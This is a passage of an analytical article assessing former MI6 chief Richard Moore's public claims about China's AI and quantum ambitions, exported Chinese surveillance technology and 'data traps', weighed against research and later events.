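# Richard Moore on China's AI and Technology Ambitions

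## Who Richard Moore is and what he said about China in public

Sir Richard Moore is a British intelligence officer and diplomat who headed the Secret Intelligence Service (SIS), Britain's foreign intelligence agency, from October 2020 to the end of September 2025. The agency is better known as MI6, and its head is called "C". In a handful of speeches and interviews, Moore argued that Britain's rivals were seeking power through artificial intelligence (AI) and quantum computing, that China was supplying other governments with tools to watch and control their people, and that a country that hands its data to Beijing gives up some of its sovereignty. He also thought Britain should work with China on certain shared problems, including AI safety.

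### Career and office

Moore was born in Libya, studied at Oxford and then at Harvard on a scholarship, and joined MI6 in 1987. The government's biography of him, *Chief of the Secret Intelligence Service (SIS)*, lists postings in Vietnam, Turkey, Pakistan and Malaysia before he moved into open diplomacy as ambassador to Turkey from 2014 to 2017 and political director of the Foreign Office from 2018 to 2020. *Appointment of the new Chief of the Secret Intelligence Service (MI6)*, the government's July 2020 announcement of his promotion, adds that he had served as deputy national security adviser. Neither document mentions a post in China. His authority on the country presumably came from what his officers and allied services told him as chief.

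MI6 gathers secret intelligence abroad, chiefly by recruiting agents, people who secretly pass it information. Its sister agencies are MI5, which works against threats inside Britain, and GCHQ, which intercepts communications. The Chief controls MI6's operations, answers to the Foreign Secretary and reports every year to the Prime Minister. The Chief is also the only serving member whom the government officially names, so in practice only the Chief can make a speech for MI6 under their own name. *First ever female MI6 Chief appointed*, the announcement of Moore's successor, Blaise Metreweli, repeats the naming rule.

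### The statements

Moore used that freedom more than earlier chiefs had. In *'More Open to Stay Secret'* (2021), a commentary for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a London defence think tank, Dan Lomas writes that Moore gave the first broadcast interview by a serving C, on Times Radio in April 2021, and was the first C on Twitter. Most of Moore's public remarks about China come from eight later occasions.

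- 30 November 2021, BBC radio: in a live interview, reported in the BBC's *MI6 boss warns of China 'debt traps and data traps'*, he warned that China uses money and data to get a hold over other countries.
- 30 November 2021, International Institute for Strategic Studies (IISS), London: later that day, in his first public speech as C, he put China at the top of MI6's priorities and said that adversaries wanted AI and quantum computing for the leverage they bring.
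- 21 July 2022, Aspen, Colorado: he told an American audience that China had overtaken counterterrorism in MI6's work, according to the organiser's transcript, Aspen Security Forum's *Fireside Chat with Richard Moore* (2022).
- 19 July 2023, Prague: Moore (2023), in *Speech by Sir Richard Moore, head of SIS, 19 July 2023*, warned again of the "data trap" and said that Britain and its allies meant to win the race for ethical and safe AI.
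- 7 September 2024, the *Financial Times*: with Bill Burns, then director of the CIA, he called China's rise the main intelligence challenge of the century, in an article that the CIA republished as Burns and Moore (2024), *Intelligence partnership helps the US and UK stay ahead*.
- 29 November 2024, Paris: Moore (2024), in *Speech by Sir Richard Moore, Chief of SIS, 29 November 2024*, spoke of an "increasingly assertive China" and of keeping lines open to his Chinese counterparts.
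- 19 September 2025, Istanbul: Moore (2025), in *Speech by Sir Richard Moore, Chief of SIS, 19 September 2025*, described China as both opportunity and threat and welcomed a role for it in secure AI.
- 14 November 2025, Bloomberg: six weeks out of office, he advised being "pretty robust at home" against Chinese spying while managing the wider relationship, in Bloomberg's *Ex-MI6 Chief Richard Moore* (2025).

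In Istanbul, Moore recalled making his "first public intervention" at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) and arguing there that MI6 must become more open to stay secret. He actually made that argument in a speech at IISS, which RUSI correctly gave as the venue in a commentary published the week after the speech.

The other flaw is that no official copy of the 2021 speech is easy to find now, although the government's website still carries the Prague, Paris and Istanbul speeches in full. Mark Rowe's article for a security trade magazine, *MI6 chief speaks*, directed readers to a transcript on MI6's website, and the trade association techUK linked to one from its summary, *Human Intelligence in the Digital Age*. The text is available mainly through long published extracts, above all those in HSToday, an American publication on homeland security. The extracts agree where they overlap,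 but they don't cover the whole speech.

### How high China ranked

Moore measured something different each time he ranked China, though the rankings sound alike. At IISS, he said MI6's "single greatest priority" was "adapting to a world affected by the rise of China", which is a wider task than spying on China. According to HSToday's extracts, this covered understanding how Beijing makes decisions and keeping MI6's officers undetected in a world full of Chinese surveillance equipment. The BBC shortened this to China being the agency's greatest priority, which left out the need to keep officers undetected.

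At Aspen, Moore said MI6 now devoted more effort to China "than any other single subject". He called the moment when China overtook counterterrorism "a very big" one for a service shaped by the attacks of September 2001 in the United States and July 2005 in London. In Prague, during the second year of the war in Ukraine, he told his Czech hosts that Russia was not his service's most important strategic focus, then immediately said that it devoted more resources to China "than anywhere else".

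When Moore and Burns appeared on stage at the *Financial Times* festival on the day their article came out, Burns said that his agency had tripled its China budget in three years, to about 20 percent of the total, and had set up a mission centre for China alone, according to the transcript published by the CIA (2024). Moore gave no figure for MI6's shift towards China, that day or in any of the eight statements, so the only evidence for that shift is his own account.

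China received the biggest share of MI6's resources, but that does not mean Moore considered it the greatest danger. He called Russia the "acute threat" on the BBC in 2021. In a speech in Istanbul four years later, he named Russia's invasion of Ukraine as the biggest challenge of his term, then gave China two paragraphs. China takes up so much effort partly because its system is so opaque, which would justify a large budget even if China meant Britain no harm. Moore told the Aspen Security Forum that because of this opacity, ministers need intelligence on China even where they want to trade with it or find common ground on climate change.

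### The official line on China

Moore's language on China closely followed government policy and in places echoed the wording of policy documents. The Integrated Review of March 2021, the main statement of foreign and security policy by Boris Johnson's government, described the "systemic challenge" that China posed to Britain's security, prosperity and values. It also called China the biggest state-based threat to Britain's economic security and an authoritarian state with different values from Britain's. Eight months later, at IISS, Moore spoke of "the systemic challenges that it poses", and techUK's summary of the speech includes the Review's line about an authoritarian state with different values almost word for word.

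Rishi Sunak's government updated the review in March 2023 and used stronger language, calling China an "epoch-defining" challenge. Its policy was to protect Britain against that challenge, align with allies and engage with Beijing. Four months later, in Prague, Moore cited the Foreign Secretary's view that Britain must both defend itself robustly and engage with China. Speaking in Paris after Labour won the 2024 election, he cited the new Prime Minister Keir Starmer's view that a strong relationship with China mattered to both countries.

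Neither version of the review called China a threat to national security without qualification. This wording later mattered in court. In September 2025 prosecutors abandoned a case against two men accused of spying for China, both of whom denied it. According to Bloomberg, the prosecutors said that China did not have the legal status of a national security threat at the time of the alleged offences. After Moore had left office, Bloomberg's Mishal Husain asked him whether China was an "active national security threat". He did not use that label, replying instead that China was "involved in activities which threaten our interests".

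### How much weight the speeches can bear

Moore said at Aspen that Xi Jinping's strategic intent is not difficult to understand, because the Chinese government set out its wish to dominate key technologies in a published plan, *Made in China 2025*. But he called China's methods for carrying out the strategy, and the capabilities it is building, "a black box". The case for listening to a serving chief of MI6 is that he reads secrets other commentators do not, but Moore could not discuss the part that Britain needs spies to learn about, and he did not.

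He also told the Aspen audience that MI6 collects intelligence and leaves the analysis to others. He said this partly to avoid a question from his interviewer, Jim Sciutto of CNN, who had asked whether MI6 ever applied its tests of political stability to the United States. Moore answered that he had "a great advantage over the CIA in that I have no analytical function". The Washington Times (2022) reported this as a plain fact about the agency. It is broadly right: MI6 supplies reports, and the Joint Intelligence Committee, which sits in the Cabinet Office, weighs them against everything else the government knows. However, Moore had offered "our assessment" of Russia's shortage of manpower earlier in the same conversation. His statements about what Beijing wants are therefore not in themselves the considered judgement of the British state, and his listeners could not tell whether they were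 based on it.

Moore's speeches had several purposes. A minister appoints the chief of MI6 and can call him to account, and AP's *Spies Seek Help from Tech Firms Against Cyber Threats* shows that the government released extracts of the IISS speech before he gave it. Moore was frank about his other purposes. Asked in 2024 why he had agreed to appear on stage, he said that an intelligence service has to earn its "license to operate" in a democracy, and that speaking was also "a great way of attracting talent". When Roula Khalaf, the editor of the Financial Times, asked whether this was a recruitment drive, he said, "Yeah, yeah." In Prague he invited Russians appalled by the war to spy for Britain, and in Istanbul he launched a dark web portal they could use to do so.

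Moore was also courting companies, which bears most directly on his remarks about technology. In HSToday's account of the IISS speech, he warned about rivals and AI, then appealed to the technology industry. He said MI6 could not match the industry's scale and would open up its "mission problems" to outsiders through a government investment fund. The warning could still be true, but it supported his appeal, so he had no reason to dwell on the rivals' weaknesses.

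Critics have focused on the lack of published evidence for Moore's claims. In *How MI6 and BBC spread China's debt trap myth*, a column for the *South China Morning Post*, Alex Lo complained that British media take a spy chief's words "as gospel". *Spy chiefs brazen pots calling the kettle black* (2024), an editorial in the state newspaper China Daily, dismissed what Burns and Moore had written as unsupported. Both are right that Moore published nothing that would let an outsider check his claims, though China Daily is not a neutral judge and the claims may still be correct.

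Events soon tested Moore's public judgements on Russia. The American and British services warned of the invasion of Ukraine when many allies doubted it, and they declassified intelligence to make the case. In July 2022 Moore said that Russian forces were about to "run out of steam", and Ukraine won back a good deal of ground that autumn. In Prague he saw "little prospect of the Russian forces regaining momentum", but by September 2024 he was describing a Russian army that was taking one village after another, with ruinous losses. On Afghanistan, he conceded to the BBC that the assessment of how fast the Taliban would advance in 2021 had been "clearly wrong". His record is respectable but imperfect. His statements on China contain few predictions definite enough to judge in the same way.

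Some of his claims cannot be checked. At Aspen he said, without giving a source, that China had "hundreds of thousands" of civilian intelligence officers. The Washington Times then reported that China had "dispatched" that many to steal secrets, which he had not said. C may be the best public source on the inner workings of MI6 or China's spy services, but the public has no way to test what he says about them. People without security clearance can check claims about technology, because research papers, chip sales, surveillance contracts and loan agreements all leave traces they can find and count.

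## The fear that a rival will lead in AI and quantum computing

In his IISS speech of November 2021, Moore said that "our adversaries are pouring money and ambition" into AI, quantum computing and synthetic biology (the redesign of living things for practical ends) because mastery of them "will give them leverage". He supported this by claiming that technology was moving fast and that the public had noticed little of it.

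### The argument of 2021

Citing "some assessments", Moore said that the next ten years might bring more technological progress than the previous hundred, with an effect as disruptive as the industrial revolution, according to DW's *UK spy chief* (2021). He hedged the forecast with "may" but called it "this stark fact" in his next sentence. He didn't name the assessments. A month earlier, the World Economic Forum's *Top 10 tech trends that will shape the coming decade* (2021) had attributed almost the same forecast to the consulting firm McKinsey, and another World Economic Forum article (2022) credited it to Peter Diamandis, an entrepreneur and futurist. It is unclear whether Moore took it from either of them. Whatever its origin, the forecast is a weak premise, because nobody has a unit for comparing a decade of technological progress with a century of it.

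Moore's argument requires only that these technologies change enough, and soon enough, to put a government without them at a disadvantage, even if the claim about the century is wrong. This is now easy to accept for AI. In December 2026 Moore's successor, Blaise Metreweli, spoke of "unprecedented leaps" in what AI can do, according to ABC News' *British spy chief warns of AI peril and cyber disruption ahead* (2026).

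Moore gave no budgets, and his sentence about money and ambition refers to "adversaries" rather than China. HSToday lists the speech's "Big Four" priorities as China, Russia, Iran and international terrorism, and the sentence doesn't single out any of them. Of the three states, only China has AI models anywhere near the best, so in practice the argument is mostly about China, though Moore didn't say so.

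Leverage is the most important step in Moore's argument and the one he explained least. On the BBC that morning he made a milder claim, that in the century's contest for power "those who command the key technologies will have an advantage" (Harding, 2021, *UK MI6 chief Richard Moore seeks help from tech sector*). Leverage is more than an advantage because it is power over someone else. A state usually gets it by controlling something that another country needs and can't easily find elsewhere, or by learning that country's secrets. Moore seems to have had both in mind. In the same interview he compared data and technology with the loans through which he said China acquired ports (Sharman, 2021, *MI6 chief warns on 'assertive' China in rare broadcast interview*). But mastering a technology doesn't produce leverage by itself, because there may be nothing to withhold if several countries master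 it or the inventor gives it away.

Moore's last premise was that society had "yet to internalise" all this, while for MI6 it was "a white-hot focus". He acknowledged that he was "paid to look at the threat side of the ledger", as quoted in the BBC's *MI6 must adapt to new technology to survive, says spy chief*.

### Whether he said the West was falling behind

Several news reports went further than Moore had. On the day of the speech, Guy Faulconbridge of Reuters wrote that Russian and Chinese intelligence agencies had rushed to harness new technologies, "sometimes at a faster pace than in the West". He was summarizing what worried Western spies and did not quote Moore on this point. DW, which credited Reuters and AP, wrote "often" where Reuters had "sometimes".

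In July 2023 an AP story, published as The Independent's *Britain's MI6 intelligence chief says AI won't replace the need for human spies*, attributed the idea to Moore himself, saying that in 2021 he had accused the West of lagging behind its adversaries. No published extract of the speech contains that accusation. The words AP quoted in support, "pouring money and ambition", describe the rivals' effort, not who is ahead. AP was also loose with a quotation in the version that ran as the South China Morning Post's *Britain's MI6 chief says his spies are using AI to disrupt flow*. There, Moore calls China his agency's "single most important strategic focus", but in Prague he had used that phrase only to say that it did not describe Russia.

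Moore's own statements were more confident. He told the BBC that free societies had an advantage over authoritarian ones, though they would have to be "very robust in fighting our corner", Sharman reported. At the Aspen Security Forum eight months later, Jim Sciutto told him that many in the West feared they were losing to China on quantum computing. Moore replied that he was "really confident we can win", because people in free societies can think freely in their universities and innovate, provided the West got "very organized".

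Jeremy Fleming, then director of Britain's GCHQ, came closer to the warning that AP described. Without action, he said in 2021, the key technologies of the future "won't be shaped and controlled by the West", according to Imperial College London's *GCHQ Director*. Even Fleming was warning about the future. A claim that the West already trailed in AI would have been hard to defend that year, when the leading laboratories were American or, in the case of Google's DeepMind, based in London.

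### China's data and what it is good for

In Prague in July 2023, Moore said that AI "in its current form" needs colossal volumes of data, and that the more data you have, the faster you can teach a machine. He said China had the advantage of "sheer scale", had added to its huge data sets at home "by hoovering up others abroad", and had authorities who were "not hugely troubled" by personal privacy. He contrasted this with Britain's people, values, technology and partnerships, and with its concentration of technology companies, leading universities and research centres, which he said was greater than anywhere else in Europe. He gave no figures for either country and ranked Britain only within Europe, not against China.

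Moore is right, up to a point, that more data means faster progress. For *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 language models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They then built Chinchilla, which had a quarter as many parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns) as DeepMind's earlier Gopher and about four times as much training text. Training used the same amount of computing power for both models, and Chinchilla did better across a wide range of tests, so data matters a great deal.

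The same experiments showed why data alone isn't enough. Hoffmann and colleagues found that developers should increase model size and the amount of training text in the same proportion, so doubling the text means doubling the size of the model. Training compute is roughly proportional to the product of the two, so making the best use of ten times as much text takes about a hundred times the compute. A country with plenty of data but too few chips can't make up for the shortage with more data.

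The kind of data matters as well. Facial recognition systems learn from many photographs of the same people, taken at different angles and in different light, with labels identifying each person. A state that holds everyone's identity photograph and runs cameras in the streets has this kind of data, so Moore's premise holds for facial recognition, including the part about weak privacy rules.

General-purpose models such as Claude or GPT learn mainly from text and computer code, much of it in English and available to developers in any country. Developers then train them further on problems whose answers a computer can check. This stage requires compute and good research methods, but hardly any personal data. Moore's example of foreign data was the vaccination records that Beijing asked for when it sold Covid vaccines abroad, which would be almost useless for training such a model.

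Personal data has a more direct use for spies. In the same speech, Moore said his officers were combining AI with bulk data to find and disrupt weapons shipments to Russia. Chinese officers could similarly search foreign travel or health records for people worth recruiting or visitors whose cover stories don't match the records. This is a good reason to worry about China's data, though the reason Moore gave was how quickly China could improve its AI.

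### How far apart the two countries are in 2026

China doesn't lead in AI, which suggests that data hasn't been the decisive ingredient. In late 2026 the strongest publicly available models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and the leading laboratories have stronger ones that they haven't released. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese, but they are some months behind the leading American models.

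Compute is China's weaker point. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia, its best chips are less energy-efficient, and Washington restricts what Nvidia may sell to Chinese buyers.

The models are surprisingly close. Chinese developers probably make up much of the difference through better research methods and by learning from published work, neither of which Moore listed among China's advantages.

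Moore's confidence at Aspen has held up for AI, though by a margin of months. The open release of China's models also complicates his point about leverage, because a government can't threaten to take away a model that people already have on their own machines. China may gain influence more slowly, as foreign companies build products on its models and come to rely on the next version, but anyone who distrusts the next version can keep using the old one.

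### The danger that Moore left unexplained

A lead of even a few months in quantum computing could do lasting damage. *In First Public Speech, UK's Spy Chief Says Country Will Invest, Innovate*, an article in the trade publication The Quantum Insider, collects Moore's 2021 remarks on the subject. He said that quantum engineering "will change entire industries" and that adversaries want quantum computing for leverage, but he did not describe what a hostile state might do with it.

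The main danger is to encryption. When two computers open a secure connection, they usually agree on a secret key by exchanging messages that an eavesdropper can see. To work out the key, the eavesdropper must solve a mathematical problem, such as finding the prime factors of an enormous number, that would take an ordinary computer far too long. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor showed that a quantum computer, which calculates using the behaviour of matter at the smallest scales, could solve these problems quickly. No one has publicly demonstrated a machine large enough to do it.

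A spy service can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it when a quantum computer becomes available, a tactic cryptographers call "harvest now, decrypt later". It threatens any secret that must be kept for a long time, and few must be kept longer than an agent's identity. In Prague, Moore told the story of a woman codenamed ECCLESIASTIC, who penetrated German intelligence in Lisbon in 1944. MI6 officers helped look after her in retirement, and the service scattered her ashes in the English Channel nearly 80 years after her wartime work.

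Suppose, for illustration, that MI6 must keep an agent's identity secret for 50 years and needs 10 years to change its encryption, and that a rival will have a working quantum computer in 15 years.

- A message that names the agent today has to stay secret until year 50. The rival can read it in year 15, which is 35 years too early.
- A message that MI6 sends in year 10, just before it completes the change, has to stay secret until year 60. The rival can read that one in year 15 as well, 45 years too early.

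The cryptographer Michele Mosca turned this reasoning into a rule. If the years a secret must last plus the years the change will take exceed the years until a quantum computer arrives, some secrets will come out too soon. Here the total is 60 years, and the computer arrives in 15. A faster change would leave fewer messages exposed, but even if MI6 switched everything overnight, the messages its rival had already recorded would still be readable in year 15.

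The example assumes that the rival intercepted the messages and that MI6 used the vulnerable kind of encryption. MI6 doesn't publish how it protects its most sensitive traffic. A service can avoid the key exchange that Shor's method attacks by giving its officers secret keys in person, but most companies and hospitals can't distribute keys that way.

Coming second is worse in quantum computing than in AI, because the first state to build a quantum computer that can break current encryption could read years of stored traffic at once, even if others caught up a few months later. But a country doesn't have to come first to defend itself. Post-quantum cryptography, which is encryption designed to withstand quantum computers, runs on ordinary machines. Britain could adopt it everywhere without owning a quantum computer, so the urgent task for its defence is to keep to its own timetable for adoption.

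### Attacks that need no quantum computer

Encryption could also fail without a quantum computer. In Doha in December 2026, Metreweli said MI6 was tracking "potentially catastrophic risks," including rogue actors using AI to attack the cryptography that underpins the global economy, ABC News reported.

If such an attack worked, the harm could resemble that of a quantum attack, with recorded traffic becoming readable years later. Moore's 2021 sentence describes adversaries who gain leverage by mastering the technology themselves, but a rogue actor might only need access to a company's model. Metreweli (2025) said in *Speech by Blaise Metreweli, Chief of SIS, 15 December 2025* that control over such technologies was shifting from states to corporations.

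### Moore's remedy

Moore wanted MI6 to work with the companies building the technology. He said at IISS that this was "to enable us to innovate faster than our adversaries", according to Computer Weekly's *MI6 will 'open up' to tech firms to innovate faster than adversaries*. He chose to do this through the National Security Strategic Investment Fund, a joint venture between the government and the British Business Bank. The government announced it in 2017 with an initial £85 million and modelled it on In-Q-Tel, the CIA's venture capital fund. The British fund buys long-term stakes in companies whose products have both commercial and security uses. Its 12 priority areas include AI, quantum technology, and ways to find or hide information that identifies people. It has backed companies including Hazy, which generates artificial data with the statistical properties of real records, and Element,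 which makes a secure messaging service.

In Istanbul four years later, Moore said Britain was backing firms in quantum computing, AI and synthetic biology, the same three fields in which he had said adversaries were investing. He also praised a centre in Milton Keynes where government engineers work on security problems with outside experts. He didn't say what either scheme had produced for MI6, perhaps for reasons of secrecy, so the public can't judge whether they worked.

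Moore also told the BBC in 2021 that Britain risked receiving technology "18 months out of date" unless it gave companies security clearance more quickly, Harding reported. That is a very long delay by the standards of 2026. A British officer who waited 18 months for clearance to use an American model could end up with an older tool than a rival who downloaded a free Chinese one.

The BBC pointed out at the time that this openness brings a risk of leaks "or worse" from partners who aren't career spies, however thoroughly MI6 vets them. Moore's plan accepts some of that risk in return for better technology, and an outsider can't tell whether it has been worth it.

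By 2024 Moore was presenting technology as a condition of good intelligence. He and Burns wrote that "maintaining technological advantage is vital to ensuring our shared intelligence advantage." They said their services used generative AI to summarise material, suggest ideas and find key information in masses of data, and were training AI to look for weaknesses in their own operations. This last use best supports their claim, because facial recognition and biometric records have made it much harder for an officer to travel under a false name. A service that falls behind on technology may therefore be unable to meet its agents safely. Moore didn't think technology would replace human agents. In Prague he had argued that as AI collects everything in the open, the secrets beyond its reach become more valuable.

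The word "shared" matters in that sentence because MI6 buys or borrows much of its technology from companies that have other customers, and a product on general sale gives no service an edge for long. The edge comes from early access. Metreweli suggested MI6 has this when she said in Doha that "we're with the labs".

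## Exported surveillance and the loss of control over data

Moore made two separate claims about Chinese technology abroad. At IISS in 2021, he said that China's "surveillance state" had targeted the Uighurs, a mostly Muslim people in the western region of Xinjiang, and cited an estimate that the authorities had arbitrarily detained a million Muslims. According to HSToday, he added that China was exporting "these technologies of control and surveillance" to other governments, "expanding the web of authoritarian control around the planet". His other claim was that a country falls into a data trap when it gives Beijing access to critical data and loses some of its sovereignty.

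A government that buys a surveillance system and uses it against its critics gains power at its citizens' expense. In a data trap, the government loses power to Beijing, and its citizens lose their privacy to a foreign state. Either can happen without the other. A police force could run Chinese cameras but keep every recording on its own servers, so that Beijing learned nothing, and a health ministry could send Beijing its patient records without owning any cameras.

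Moore said the technology was going to "other governments". Cordon (2021) changed this to "other authoritarian regimes" in *Chinese spies are targeting the UK, warns MI6 chief*. Moore's wording is more accurate because many of the buyers are democracies.

### What China sells

*Exporting the Tools of Dictatorship*, a 2025 article by the American political scientists Carter and Carter, describes several ways governments have used Chinese equipment for repression. Street cameras feed video to police command centres, where software matches faces. Telecoms networks built by Huawei often include devices that inspect internet traffic and can block it. Researchers have found these devices in 72 countries, at least 18 of which have used them for censorship. In Venezuela, Huawei's smaller rival ZTE helped build a national identity card linked to records of people's voting behaviour, party membership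 and medical history.

Companies that sell surveillance technology sometimes also provide staff. In 2018, Ugandan police put spyware on the phone of Bobi Wine, a musician who had become a leading opponent of President Yoweri Museveni. Drawing on a *Wall Street Journal* investigation, Carter and Carter write that Huawei engineers who shared an office with the police then helped them read his encrypted messages and track him. Huawei denied the newspaper's account.

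The most direct link to Xinjiang is also in Uganda. In 2015 Museveni formally received a "Safe City" platform for the capital, Kampala, from the Chinese ambassador. A research database of Chinese development projects compares it to a system that had improved "the efficiency of Uighur police" in Urumqi, Xinjiang's capital. Kampala's platform had only 20 cameras at 10 locations, though in 2019 Uganda ordered a facial recognition system from Huawei for $126 million. The system in Xinjiang also relies on checkpoints, phone searches and mass detention, which companies can't export. Foreign buyers therefore get only parts of China's surveillance state, and they decide what to build with them.

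### Who buys it

Early attempts to measure the trade produced very different totals. Greitens (2020) compared reports from 2018 and 2019 that covered 18, 43 and 52 countries, while Huawei claimed customers in more than 100. The researchers were counting different things, and Huawei had a commercial reason to report a high number. *Export of Digital Surveillance Technologies From China to Developing Countries* points out that none of these totals measures how buyers use the systems.

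Steven Feldstein's *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (2019), for the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, was the most influential of these early surveys. With one full-time researcher and some volunteers, it gathered about 1,300 sources on 75 importing countries. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2025), in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, checked those sources and could confirm an AI trade deal in only 313. They then searched the websites and press coverage of thousands of surveillance companies and ended up with 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, of which China made 250 and the United States 215.

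Because China exports a lot of everything, a raw count of its surveillance AI sales can mislead. Beraja and colleagues therefore looked at which pairs of countries traded in surveillance AI and which traded in other advanced goods, such as robotic and genomic products. Relative to those goods and to other exporters, China was 47 percentage points more likely to sell surveillance AI to a given country. Its sales also leaned towards autocracies and weak democracies by about 22 percentage points, while American sales showed no such lean.

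| Average deals per importing country, 2008–2021 | From China | From the US | From all suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mature democracies | 1.6 | 2.4 | 18.2 |
| Weak democracies and autocracies | 2.2 | 0.8 | 8.5 |

Mature democracies buy more than twice as much of this technology as other countries, and they buy a fair amount of it from China, so a Chinese sale alone is weak evidence of repression. The database is also broad enough to include a security system that the German company Bosch supplied for a bridge linking Hong Kong, Zhuhai and Macao. It relies on deals that companies announced and gives a price for only about one in twenty of them.

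The trade has continued since 2021. Inter Press Service's *Rapid Rise of Smart City Surveillance Tech Across Africa to Spy on Citizens* (2026) reports on a study of 11 African countries by the Institute of Development Studies, a British research centre. The governments had spent at least $2 billion on camera networks that recognise faces and number plates, and Chinese companies supplied and financed the vast majority. Nigeria spent the most, at over $470 million. Mauritius, long considered one of Africa's steadiest democracies, came second with $456 million, or roughly $350 per inhabitant, compared with about $2 in Nigeria. The true total is higher, because two countries released no figures and the accounts of the other nine had gaps.

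### Whether China pushes or buyers pull

Much of the evidence suggests that customers drive the trade in surveillance technology, although Moore's phrase about China "expanding the web" implies that Beijing does. Carter and Carter examined 153 Huawei projects in 64 countries between 2000 and 2017, worth about $1.6 billion. Populous countries, poor countries and countries that already received Chinese aid were more likely to get them. After controlling for such factors, Carter and Carter found that autocracies were no more likely than democracies to be customers.

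Price matters a great deal, and Chinese suppliers often charge 30 to 40 percent less than Western ones, according to *China’s Smart Cities in Africa* by CSIS, an American think tank. State subsidies and loans help make those prices possible, and they make buying much easier, although Beijing may not choose the customers. Semafor's *Africa’s rising spending on Chinese surveillance tech* (2026) describes a typical package, in which a $250 million loan from China's export-import bank might require the borrower to buy Hikvision cameras and a command centre built by Huawei or ZTE.

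Some of the demand is the kind Moore was worried about. Beraja and colleagues found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI in years of political unrest. A large increase in unrest (one standard deviation) was associated with an increase of roughly 7 to 10 percentage points in the chance of a deal that year. The lower estimate is only marginally significant, but the other results make the link persuasive. Purchases did not rise in the years before the unrest. During unrest, these governments did not buy more American surveillance AI or more of China's other advanced goods, and mature democracies did not buy more Chinese surveillance AI.

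This does not really contradict Carter and Carter, because communications projects made up about 90 percent of the value of the Huawei deals they studied. Every government wants phone networks, but facial recognition appeals particularly to a government that fears protesters.

Critics of the Western argument also point out that China is far from the only seller. In September 2023 the Institute of Development Studies reported that five African governments were buying surveillance tools from American, British, European and Israeli firms as well as Chinese ones. Western companies do sell to repressive governments, but China sells those governments much more facial recognition. American companies' own export restrictions do not seem to explain the difference. Only three of the 23 American companies in Beraja and colleagues' data had published any, and American sales leaned even further towards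 mature democracies before the first of these, in 2018.

### Whether the systems increase repression

A government that owns a surveillance system may not use it for repression, or may use it poorly. In later work, Feldstein describes governments that imported these tools and then struggled to operate them.

Carter and Carter tried to measure directly how Huawei technology affects digital repression. For each country that received the technology, they used countries that received none to estimate how its digital repression would otherwise have developed. The estimate had to fit the country's record for at least five years before the deal, and they counted any later gap between the estimate and the actual record as the effect. In autocracies, internet filtering, internet shutdowns and social media monitoring all rose by 20 to 25 percent of the difference between an average autocracy and an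 average democracy. Arrests for online posts rose by about 10 percent of that difference. They found no clear or consistent effect in democracies, although those with weak courts, media and civil society were more likely to monitor social media or shut down the internet.

These results depend on ratings by experts, who might rate any country with many Chinese projects more harshly. Carter and Carter checked for this and found that Chinese aid, weapons and official loans had no similar effect on the ratings. A greater weakness, for judging Moore's claim, is that the study measures Huawei's business as a whole, so it doesn't show how much of the effect comes from the face-matching cameras that people associate with Xinjiang.

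The evidence is thinner for facial recognition. Countries that bought Chinese surveillance AI during unrest also saw the quality of their elections decline, but Beraja and colleagues suggest that a government's decision to tighten control may have caused both. They found a similar but less certain decline among governments that bought from the United States. They also report that only 1 of 21 heavier importers later became a consolidated democracy, compared with 5 of 23 lighter importers. If imports made no difference, a gap at least that wide in the same direction would still occur by chance about one time in nine.

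Inter Press Service's report on the African study says that Mozambique's government has placed cameras where support for the opposition is concentrated, and that government critics in Zimbabwe fear facial recognition is there to target them. The researchers found no compelling evidence that the systems had reduced terrorism or serious crime, the usual reason for buying them.

Moore was right that China exports these technologies and to worry about what autocrats do with them. The least supported part of his claim is the word "web", which suggests a connected system with Beijing at the centre, whereas the research describes many governments, each watching its own people.

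### Why MI6 cares about other countries' cameras

Moore had a professional as well as a moral reason to dislike these exports, because his officers had to run agents undetected in places where "Made in China" equipment was common.

Suppose an MI6 officer visits a country posing as a shipping consultant, and the border police store his photograph and fingerprints. Seven years later he returns with a new name and a flawless passport. A border guard would once have had to remember his face to recognize him, but now a computer compares it with the faces of everyone who has ever entered and links his two identities.

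The agent is in more danger than the officer. If the local security service begins to suspect one of its own officials, it can search months of stored video for the people who were near him. A meeting that nobody noticed at the time can expose the agent a year later, and unlike the officer, the agent usually has no diplomatic immunity and no home country to fly back to. The host government sees this as a legitimate use of the system, because catching foreign spies is part of its job.

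A German or South Korean camera would expose an intelligence officer just as well as a Chinese camera would, so Chinese manufacture matters to MI6 mainly if it lets Beijing see the recordings. An officer exposed in Kampala might then be identified in Shanghai too. Moore implied that Chinese equipment was a special problem but never said publicly that Beijing had such access.

### How a data trap is supposed to work

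A surveillance system becomes a data trap when the supplier can access the data it collects. In *Digital Sovereignty in Postcolonial Africa*, Jili counts 16 African governments that use Huawei surveillance technology in their daily work and refers to the "leasing" of African sovereignty. The best-known allegation of such access concerns the African Union headquarters in Addis Ababa, which China paid for and built. In 2018 *Le Monde* reported that the building's computers had been sending data to Shanghai every night for years. Beijing denied it. If true, the report describes theft, whereas Moore was warning mostly about data that governments agree to hand over.

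Moore told the BBC in 2021 that if you let another country have "really critical data about your society", then "over time that will erode your sovereignty". In Prague in 2023, he said that governments have a duty to protect the data produced by their citizens and by national health or infrastructure projects.

Moore did not explain how losing the data leads to losing sovereignty, but the steps are not hard to infer. Medical records could show a foreign power which ministers are ill or have something to hide. Plans of an electricity grid show where it is weakest. The foreign power can use this knowledge to pressure individuals or to bargain with their government. If relations worsen, the country that handed over the data can't take it back, because nobody can prove that every copy is gone.

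Any foreign power could do this, including a friendly one. Moore singled out China because its partners have "no recourse to an independent judiciary or free press". A country that thinks an American company has misused its data can sue in an American court or take the story to an American newspaper. Neither protection is perfect, but a foreign government has little hope of either in China. This is a fair reason to be more careful with Beijing. It explains why a data trap would be dangerous, but it doesn't show that countries have fallen into one.

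### The Covid vaccine example

Moore's main example was China's sale of Covid vaccines abroad. He said in Prague that China "often ensured" that buyers would have to share their vaccination data with Beijing, but he named no country or contract. The Record's *Head of MI6 warns that China is setting ‘data traps’ for partners* repeated the claim without adding evidence.

Hungary published its contract for five million doses of the vaccine made by Sinopharm, a Chinese state company. Euronews (2021) reported a price of €30 a dose and a delivery schedule. The price and schedule are irrelevant to Moore's claim, and one contract could not show what China "often" did.

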